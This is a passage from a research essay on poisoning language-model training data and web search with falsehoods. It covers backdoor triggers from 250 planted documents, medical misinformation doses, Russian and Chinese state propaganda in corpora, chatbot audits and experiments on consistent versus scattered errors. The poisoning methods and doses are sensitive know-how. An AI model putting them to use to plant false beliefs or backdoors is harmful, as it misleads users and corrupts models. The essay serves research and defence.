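Alber, Yang and colleagues tested data poisoning in medicine, where false beliefs can injure people. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of their study in *Nature Medicine*, describes how they planted false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset that includes medical papers from PubMed alongside ordinary web text. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told NYU Langone that the models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified data.

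Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that one test in the study replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 machine-written articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Zhang and colleagues used the same dose for a single comparison, while this test spread it across a whole subject. The 4.8% increase is modest, and it measures harmful content in general, so it doesn't show whether the model adopted any particular false claim or became less reliable about vaccines overall.

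The poisoned models still did well on common medical benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article on the use of these models in clinics, concludes that benchmark scores cannot serve as the main sign of safety. A false belief about one subject affects only a few of the hundreds or thousands of questions in a benchmark, so the average score barely changes. The other experiments had similar results. Churina and colleagues found no significant change on TruthfulQA in six of their eight conditions, even though their models had begun to give false answers to basic questions.

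Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking what a model writes against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks for each one in the graph, and flags those that the graph does not support.

A screen of this kind has an advantage against consistent falsehoods because it checks each claim against an outside reference, regardless of how well the claims fit together. It also works whether the falsehood came from pretraining or from a web page the chatbot had just read. But it depends on a reference that experts keep accurate and up to date. Medicine has such references, while nobody maintains one for the opening dates of minor bridges. The screen can also flag true findings that are too new to be in the graph.

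### The 250-document result

The best-known result in this field comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training corpus, which taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. They trained larger models on proportionally more clean text, and for the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that amount.

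The team judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly degraded. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The change was sudden here too. The two largest models showed little effect until they had seen roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, and then the gibberish increased steeply.

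The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data in other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how many successive updates to the weights include planted text.

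All of these behaviours depended on a trigger. None of the models learned a false belief about the world, and the team did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the behaviours as simple and low-stakes. It adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

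Some accounts stretch the result to cover false beliefs. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), cites the study in a discussion of Russian propaganda. It describes 250 malicious documents as enough to compromise the answers of very large models, and doesn't mention the trigger. It also states that only full retraining can remove such content, although Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened one of their backdoors. Nolan (2025), by contrast, explained in *Fortune* that a specific phrase or pattern triggers the planted behaviour.

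### Counting documents or measuring shares

The experiments report their doses in different units, which makes them look more alike, or more different, than they are.

| Study | Planted text | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, beliefs | 100 million tokens on 100 comparisons | 0.1% | 100 billion tokens of pretraining text |
| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | 1 million tokens in 2,000 articles | 0.001% | 100 billion tokens of training text |
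| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 420,000 tokens in 250 documents | 0.0035% | 12 billion tokens of pretraining text |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 420,000 tokens in 250 documents | 0.00016% | 260 billion tokens of pretraining text |
| Churina and colleagues | Varied with the ratio | 10–100% | Passages about the test facts only |

In a modern corpus, the number of planted tokens needed depends heavily on whether their share or their count matters. Matching the vaccine experiment in the 5.9 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix would take 59 million planted tokens if the share matters, but only the original one million if the count does. For the larger dose used by Zhang and colleagues, the figures are 5.9 billion and 100 million.

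For backdoors, the evidence favours the view that the number of poisoned pages matters more than their share of the corpus. Beliefs may behave differently, because a false year competes with pages that give the true one, while a backdoor trigger has almost no competing pages. If the corpus doubles and the honest pages about the bridge double with it, from 40 to 80, the same 60 false pages fall from 60% of the pages about the bridge to 43%. With ten times the original number of honest pages, they fall to 13%.

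Whether a model adopts a false belief may depend most on the planted documents' share of the text on that subject, rather than on their number or their share of the whole corpus. Churina and colleagues varied this share, and the answers followed it closely. Adding 250 false pages would hardly change the balance for a famous fact with thousands of true pages behind it, but could easily outnumber everything true written about a minor bridge.

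Graf and colleagues' results fit this account but don't prove it. They kept the planted share of the training data constant and trained larger models on more data, so their largest model saw 20 times as many planted tokens as their smallest. Yet before instruction tuning, the two models favoured the planted brand by a similar amount. If the number of planted tokens alone determined the size of the effect, the largest model should have favoured the brand much more, unless the effect had already reached its maximum in the small models. Zhang and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. They also tried lower doses only for triggered gibberish, which survived post-training at 0.001%, so they didn't measure how little text it takes to plant a belief.

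### Agreement that nobody varied

These experiments are strong evidence that a false claim does not need a supporting story. They do not show that agreement is unimportant, because the planted texts in the belief experiments already agreed about the answer. Every planted exchange about Mont Blanc described it as taller than Everest, and every false passage about the hockey puck called it a ball. In the terms of the bridge example, this is like planting 1947 sixty times rather than sixty different years.

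Repeating one wrong answer is the simplest form of consistency, so the case for quantity partly depends on consistency. If the false passages had named many different capitals for France, Paris would probably have remained the most likely answer. The 2,000 articles in the vaccine experiment could contain many conflicting claims, but a total for harmful content doesn't separate the effect of those claims from the effect of claims that agree, so the experiment is not clear evidence that quantity works without consistency.

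The experiments leave the role of plausibility almost as unclear. Churina and colleagues used only believable wrong answers, so they couldn't compare them with absurd ones. Zhang and colleagues mixed comparisons that few people could get wrong with others that were matters of opinion, and reported averages for each group.

None of the experiments described here compared consistent falsehoods with the same amount of scattered ones. A fair test would keep the true pages, the number of false pages and their length the same, and change only whether the false pages agree. Even then, if the consistent pages all repeated one false answer, that answer would appear more often than any of the scattered ones. To avoid this, the pages would have to agree without repeating one answer. Krestnikov's wrong rules produced errors of that kind, but in mathematics rather than in claims about the world.

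## The view that the danger lies more in search than in training data

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A program finds pages related to the question and adds passages from them to the prompt. The model then draws on those passages as well as on what it learned in training.

Suppose an adversary invents a story that the Vellan Bridge collapsed last Tuesday. To change a model's weights, the story has to get through a crawl, several filters and a training run, and then compete with everything else in the corpus about the bridge. A chatbot that searches the web only has to find a page containing the story in its results, which could happen the same evening.

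The main argument against this view is that falsehoods learned in training are harder to fix. A developer can block a site from a chatbot's search results at once, as DFRLab points out, but a falsehood in the weights stays there until further training removes it. Much of the dispute over which route matters more has been about a single group of Russian websites.

### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

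The Pravda network (Russian for "truth") consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. About 40 are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The operators republish and translate material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies, and write little or nothing themselves. They put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

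A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published the audit that made the network famous, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and they tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Gizmodo reported that they debunked the claims in 48% and gave no real response in 18%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources, according to The Daily Declaration (2025).

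The 33% comes from questions about claims NewsGuard already knew the network had spread, many of them obscure. One was that President Zelensky had spent €14.2 million of Western military aid on a mountain retreat that Hitler used to visit. Another was that an official in Ukraine's defence ministry had stolen $46 million. Few people would ask a chatbot about either unless they had already come across the story, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

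Sadeghi and Blachez also accused the network of deliberately infiltrating chatbots. They cited John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, as evidence of intent. In January 2025 Dougan told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His statement shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that it worked or that Pravda's operators shared it.

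The audit also did not establish how the claims got into the answers. A chatbot that can search may repeat a page that was not in its model's training data. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about search results and web crawlers together, and Meduza (2025) said that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic with so little reliable text that a few unreliable pages dominate search results. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that data voids, rather than a successful campaign to groom models, explain why chatbots sometimes cite Pravda sites.

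On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. They used the ordinary web versions and left it to each chatbot whether to search. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely followed stories found only on Pravda sites, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

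Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from five of the ten more obscure questions, none from questions about well-known claims, and 28 of them came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But of the other 30, ten presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified the site itself as a source of disinformation.

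Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticised NewsGuard's earlier audit for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers as repeating a false claim even though the chatbot flagged it as disinformation.

Their data support the data-void account of the citations quite well, but they support it less well for the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Those 14 might have come from other pages, from training or from guesswork. The team thought guesswork unlikely, because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions and none invented a web address, but they could not rule it out.

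The concentration of errors in obscure topics is also consistent with training as the source. A topic with few reliable pages for a search engine to find also has few in a training corpus, and a small number of planted documents should have the most influence on such topics. Both explanations predict errors about the Armenian laboratories and very few about whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine.

The 416 answers also contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would, because they cover only 13 questions and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary.

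### Telling a learned falsehood from a retrieved one

The simplest test is to ask the same question with search on and then off. If the false answer disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page. If it remains, the model either learned it in training or guessed it. Asking about similar claims that nobody has ever made would help distinguish the two.

Dates can also show whether a model got a falsehood from search or from its training data. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry falsely announced that its forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Researchers working for the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that rates the disinformation risk of news sites, asked two models about this for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). In one answer, Mistral Large said that Russia had taken the village "as of August 2026". A model whose training data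 ended before July could only have got this from a search.

Citations are weaker evidence of a chatbot's sources than they seem. The same researchers found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced links, so they had to read the text of its answers to work out which sources it had used. Alyukov and colleagues noted that chatbots often cite pages that contradict what they have just written.

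Another approach is to block the suspect pages and check whether the model still repeats the claim. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, pages from those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers; with it, they appeared for one. Yet about as many answers agreed with the false claim (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The numbers are too small to show a difference, but they suggest that the model could find the same claims elsewhere or had already learned them. The first possibility is quite likely. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey et al., 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages and found pro-Kremlin narratives on mainstream sites as well as on known propaganda outlets.

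Researchers can test whether a model has learned from a particular text by giving it the beginning and seeing whether it produces the rest. Long word-for-word matches are strong evidence that the text was in the training data. They don't show that the model treats the text as true, since a model can continue a propaganda article and still answer a neutral question correctly. The best evidence of whether it treats the text as true comes from training two copies of a model on data that differ only in the planted text. Outsiders can do this with open models but not with commercial ones.

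### Why audits disagree

Several larger audits have appeared since, with results that at first look impossible to reconcile.

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an audit by the British think tank Demos, which collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group, set up the foundation, and the EU has sanctioned it. GDI looked for data voids by choosing claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe by far the largest audit. Their software generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news reports on Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

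| Audit and date of publication | Source of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | A mix of well-known and obscure false claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
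| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda narratives | Under 10% |

Part of the gap arises because GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Chance also contributes. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral's replies ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to reporting it as fact.

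Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. In Greene and Shapiro's audit, the rate fell further when the questions came from ordinary news rather than propaganda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, another think tank, found something similar when it measured sources instead of claims. Almost a quarter of its queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views brought up Kremlin-linked sources, compared with just over 10% of its neutral ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticize earlier audits for relying on a few questions chosen by opaque methods, and this criticism seems right.

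Their figure is the best available estimate of how often people meet propaganda in a chatbot, but an adversary can choose the topic. Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids mainly as a weakness in the supply of reliable news, and recommend filling them with better journalism. That can work for a real but neglected subject. It is harder for an invented event such as the capture of Volnoye, because reporters had no reason to cover the town that day. A fabricated story creates its own data void, at least until somebody debunks it.

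There is some evidence that products that rely more on search are worse at handling false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These summaries may use different models and less computing, so search may not fully explain the difference.

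### What reaches the training data

None of this shows that training is safe. DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl's archive and found that it held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even the larger number is a tiny share of an archive whose monthly releases each contain roughly two billion pages.

DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had got into Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta without post-training. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue the text.

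- The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It also reproduced most of a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
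- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. The crawler had stored the pages DFRLab checked without their article text, so a model had nothing to learn from them.

The audit tested a model whose training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda's operators had published most of their material, so it could not show whether any model has learned from the network. It did find that Pravda pages had reached the Common Crawl archive and that an RT article had reached a model. DFRLab also warns that developers filter what they take from Common Crawl, as Meta does, and that nobody can reconstruct a training set from the text a model reproduces.

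The two Russian results also differ less than they seem to. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and RT's article may well have been copied onto other sites. A model could have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages once each and learned a claim they shared, without being able to recite any of them. The absence of a detectable trace is therefore weak evidence that the pages had no effect. DFRLab's prediction that the new Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" goes well beyond what it tested. At least one developer already removes the network's sites from its training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

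Graf and colleagues showed that an adversary can get text into a crawl through reader comments, without owning a website. Their estimate of 0.13%, made with a method they call HalfLife, assumes the adversary posts on every page with comments, so it measures the potential reach of this route, not what a real campaign would achieve. A similar analysis of automated advertisements found almost no way to get text into a crawl through them, because the crawled pages didn't contain the advertisements' text.

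Some developers now use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the odd strings used in some attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change beliefs. This is expected, since a rewriting model is supposed to keep what a passage asserts. Even so, instruction tuning then removed most of the poisoning's effect in the study's larger models.

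Earlier concern centred on Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimated that an adversary could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the snapshots that developers download. A snapshot can preserve a bad edit that volunteers later undo. Falsehoods can also enter training data through Wikipedia more slowly and indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports many Pravda links among the encyclopaedia's sources. When an editor summarises a claim from one of those pages, the claim can enter a training corpus with no visible connection to the network.

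### State media in the weights

The best evidence against a search-only view comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 from an app that promotes official ideology. They searched for long passages of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived largely from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

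Commercial models had apparently trained on such text too. When the team gave them the first ten words of a phrase typical of state-coordinated media, the models completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the dataset. Newer models do so substantially more often, according to a later post by Messing, a team member.

The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on scripted articles and gave it ordinary English-language post-training. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The model did not use search, so the change must have come from the weights. The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues report on their project page that human raters judged the answer to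 a Chinese prompt more favourable than the answer to the same prompt in English in 75.3% of comparisons. Other Chinese text could explain part of that difference.

These experiments measured favourable attitudes, not belief in particular false claims, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been largely unintentional. Even so, audits of individual false stories would miss this kind of influence, because a chatbot can reject the story about the Armenian laboratories and still describe a government in the terms that government prefers.

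The supply of such text depends partly on what other publishers do. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that newspapers in democracies often charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media from countries such as Russia and China is free to copy. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect in FineWeb, a large open training corpus. Among English pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the final rise, from about 60% to 93%, came after independent broadcasters opted out of crawling.

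State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Content from outlets classed as "controlled" isn't necessarily false, and the category now includes the US agency behind Voice of America. Smaller languages are more exposed. State media supplied 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, so a data void in those languages can cover most of politics.

The same articles also affect answers through search. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the largest effect. Search is clearly an easier route than training for a new, specific falsehood such as the claimed capture of Volnoye. But training matters at least as much when a state repeats a slant over many years, and blocking a few sites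 from search results would not remove that slant.

### How consistent these networks are

Pravda is an obvious real-world comparison for the Vellan Bridge example, but it has only some of that example's kinds of consistency.

Its operators publish the same items again and again. Deduplication would remove many of the copies within one language. It would miss translations, but these are spread across languages, so they do less to outnumber the true pages in any one of them.

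There is less agreement between separately written documents. The network does no reporting of its own, so any such agreement comes from its sources, for example when a state news agency and a blogger each write up the same allegation.

Agreement between related claims is probably weakest, although nobody seems to have measured it. The stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia support one another, but those about the burning of a Trump effigy, a theft at the defence ministry and the purchase of Hitler's retreat have little in common beyond making Ukraine look bad. An aggregator takes whatever its sources publish, and nobody checks new stories against earlier ones. The documents that Slocum and colleagues wrote for their experiments were much more tightly connected, because every detail followed from one false premise.

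The network's sites are designed to look separate, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes them as "seemingly independent". Their apparent independence may impress a hurried reader more than it does a model. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude noted that every report it had found went back to the Russian defence ministry.

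Pravda mostly tests what happens when someone repeats many loosely related claims very often, so the low rates of repetition in most audits are poor evidence on whether a carefully connected falsehood would be hard to correct.

China's scripted news is a closer match, because newspapers across the country carry the same account, often in the same words. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so the wording had spread well beyond its source. Waight and colleagues also trained other copies of Llama 2 on unscripted Chinese state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates. This made the model more favourable to the government too, but by less than the same number of scripted articles did. The scripts' uniformity may have contributed to the difference, but they are presumably also more flattering than what journalists write themselves,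 and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

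## Whether training filters out scattered errors but not consistent ones

Testing the effect of consistency alone requires training data in which true and false statements are equally common and similar in form, and only how much the false statements agree with each other varies. Krestnikov has come closest to this by training small language models from scratch on mathematics in which half the solutions are wrong.

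The first version of that work, from March 2026, reported that models had a strong preference for correct answers over random errors, but none over errors that followed a single false rule. The latest version reports a much smaller difference between the two cases, because Krestnikov found that the original test showed a preference for correct answers even when a model had none.

### One problem with two solutions

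Krestnikov wrote a program that generated four kinds of problems (multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation) with worked solutions. The main corpus had 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, so the largest was about a seventh the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

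One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. With random errors, the wrong solution contains a mistake at some step and might end in 2x + 11. With consistent errors, every wrong solution to that kind of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. This rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, giving a final answer of 2x + 5. Someone who knows the rule can predict the wrong answers to new problems of that kind, which isn't possible with random errors.

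Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would give half of its probability to the right ones in both conditions. The models started with no knowledge of algebra, unlike those in which Churina and colleagues overwrote well-known facts, so any preference for right solutions had to come from the corpus.

### Why the truth can win every comparison without being preferred

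The March version relied on a pairwise test, which compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution to the same problem. When the errors were random, the correct solution had the higher probability in 65% of comparisons in the smallest models and 85% in the largest. When the errors followed the false rule, it had the higher probability in about half.

A random error can take many forms, and a model can't predict which one will appear, so it divides its probability among them. Suppose half the answers to a problem in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among four wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong one. The correct answer is then more probable than any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable as the correct one.

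| Model that only copies frequencies | Four possible wrong answers | One possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Result of the pairwise test | The truth always wins | A tie |
| Truth's share against all wrong answers | 50% | 50% |

Scattered wrong years for the Vellan Bridge lose to 1931 for the same reason.

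The revised measure, in the last row of the table, adds up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ))

A model that copies frequencies and can do the mathematics scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong solutions there are. The measure requires a list of all the wrong solutions, which is possible for generated algebra but not for most ordinary prose. The pairwise test is adequate when there is only one rival answer, as in the tests that Li and colleagues ran on newspapers and novels, which compared one invented biography with one other.

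One of Krestnikov's own experiments shows that the pairwise test can mislead badly. Krestnikov trained the smallest models on errors from several false rules, choosing a rule at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the truth's score on the pairwise test from about 47% to 78%, and ten rules raised it to 88%. But the truth's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The extra rules had only split the false answers' share among more alternatives. The pairwise scores were the most striking result in the March version, because a second false rule seemed to be enough to restore the preference for truth.

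### A nine-point advantage

For the 86-million-parameter models, the truth's share against random errors in the main corpus was 59.0%. It would have been 77.6% if the truth had been compared with only one sampled error. The preference for the truth is therefore real, but it is nine points above 50% rather than 28.

Krestnikov repeated the measurement on a second corpus, in which problems did not come in contradictory pairs. Half of the texts again had right solutions, and the other half had wrong ones.

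| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors | Second corpus, random errors | Second corpus, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

When the errors in the main corpus followed a consistent rule, models gave the true solution more probability than the false one in 43.5% to 48.8% of problems. The false solutions were a little shorter on average, and a model tends to give a shorter text more probability because it has fewer tokens to predict, so these figures may not show the slight preference for the falsehood that the March version reported. Among problems whose two solutions had the same length, the figure was 46.7–49.3%.

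The very low shares at the top of the main corpus column reflect poor arithmetic rather than a preference for wrong answers. A model that has not learned the arithmetic spreads probability across many wrong answers. In a calibration test, Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with only correct solutions. The largest model gave the correct answer 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%. The smaller models therefore show no preference for truth on the main corpus, but their poor arithmetic could be hiding one.

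In a further experiment at 86 million parameters, each problem came with one correct solution and either one, two or four random errors. With four errors, a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share. The actual share was 36.1%, or 31.4% among problems with solutions of equal length. This rests on two training runs per condition, but it suggests that adding more scattered errors doesn't eliminate the preference for correct solutions.

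### What the models write

Users see a model's answers, not its probabilities, so Krestnikov had the models solve 500 problems and checked their answers with algebra software. The models chose the most probable next token at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors got 52.8% right, while those trained on the consistent rule got 35.5%. At 3.5 million parameters, the figures were 31.1% and 20.8%.

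The gap was widest in factoring, where the larger models got 70.4% right after training on random errors and 38.3% after training on consistent ones. No model completed a multi-step arithmetic problem correctly, which lowers both averages.

This difference is larger than expected from the nine-point advantage, and part of it probably comes from the same splitting that spoiled the pairwise test. If the wrong answers divide half the probability among themselves, the right answer can be the most probable one even when it gets no more probability than the wrong answers combined. Here the splitting is a real benefit to the user, not a flaw in the measurement.

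In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can be far more accurate than its sources when their wrong answers differ. They simulated 100 sources writing about fictional people, places and things. Each source was right about only 20% of the facts and had its own random wrong answers for the rest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on this writing. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about as often as a single source when it picked answers in proportion to their probabilities.

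The model had apparently learned little more than how often each answer appeared, yet it outperformed every source it had learned from. Training didn't need to favour the truth as long as the wrong answers disagreed with one another. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote doesn't help.

A consistent falsehood doesn't have the disadvantage that scattered errors do, so the model favors whichever rule, true or false, appears more often in the training data. Krestnikov tested this in the smallest models on the second corpus, with the false rule appearing more often than the true one.

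| Correct and false solutions in training | Pairs in which the false solution was more probable |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 53% |
| 40% and 60% | 72% |
| 30% and 70% | 85% |
| 20% and 80% | 90% |

Each problem has only one wrong answer, so the pairwise test is sound. But the figures are percentages of problems, not probabilities of the false answer. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would favour the false solution in every pair once it was in the majority, so 72% doesn't show that training exaggerates a majority. The second row has the same ratio as the Vellan Bridge, with its 40 true pages and 60 false ones.

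Krestnikov makes no equivalent claim about this corpus when random errors outnumber correct solutions. Correct solutions still won 60% of comparisons when they made up only a tenth of the total, but that figure can't be interpreted because so many different errors were possible.

### Errors that a model can predict

A false rule is shorter to describe than a set of random errors, gives one wrong answer per problem instead of many, and produces answers that a model can learn to predict. To find out how much this last difference matters, Krestnikov ran more experiments with larger models, based on the open Qwen3 family's design, and scored them on problems that had not appeared in training.

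In these experiments the wrong answer to a product a × b was the right answer plus an offset. In most versions the offset came from a fixed table of ten numbers, and the versions differed in how they chose it. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. For example, if the table had 6 in the place for the digit 3, every problem in which that number ended in 3 got an answer 6 too large. In harder versions the choice depended on the sum of two or three last digits. In another version the offset depended on every number in the problem, and the wrong answers came from a wider range. This rule was also fixed, but no model learned it.

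| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Truth's share, 474 million parameters | Truth's share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a fixed rule that no model learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% | Not run |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% | Not run |
| By one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |
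| No wrong answers (calibration) | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The errors in the second row were perfectly systematic, yet the models favored the truth over them as much as over random errors, because they could not detect the pattern. The truth therefore loses its advantage when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. If that carries over to web text, the same planted pages could act as scattered errors for a weak model and as a consistent falsehood for a stronger one.

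The 43.4% is below the 50% that a model copying frequencies would give the truth. Errors that the model can partly predict may pull it towards the false system, or the model may assign less probability to the correct answer and spread the rest over many wrong ones.

Some of the evidence favours the second reading. The true answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer the rule produces. If these averages described a single problem, the model would give roughly 43% of the probability to the truth, 23% to the rule's answer and a third to wrong answers the rule would never give. A model that had fully adopted the false system would not spread its probability this way. But Krestnikov deleted the models and kept only ratios of probabilities, which aren't enough to show which reading is right. The random and predictable versions also used different problems,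 so one group of models may have been better at arithmetic.

Across these runs, which used five model sizes from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the truth's share stayed between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors and between 49.3% and 50.7% against a single false rule. The advantage over random errors is small and shows no sign of growing with model size. By contrast, the March version described a preference that rose steadily with size, which would have been encouraging for the much larger models that people use.

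I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, because the models above a billion parameters had only two runs per condition and processed less than half of their training text. Model design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design scored only 51.2% against random errors, while a Qwen3 model of nearly the same size scored 56.8%.

### A false rule that lost, and three withdrawn claims

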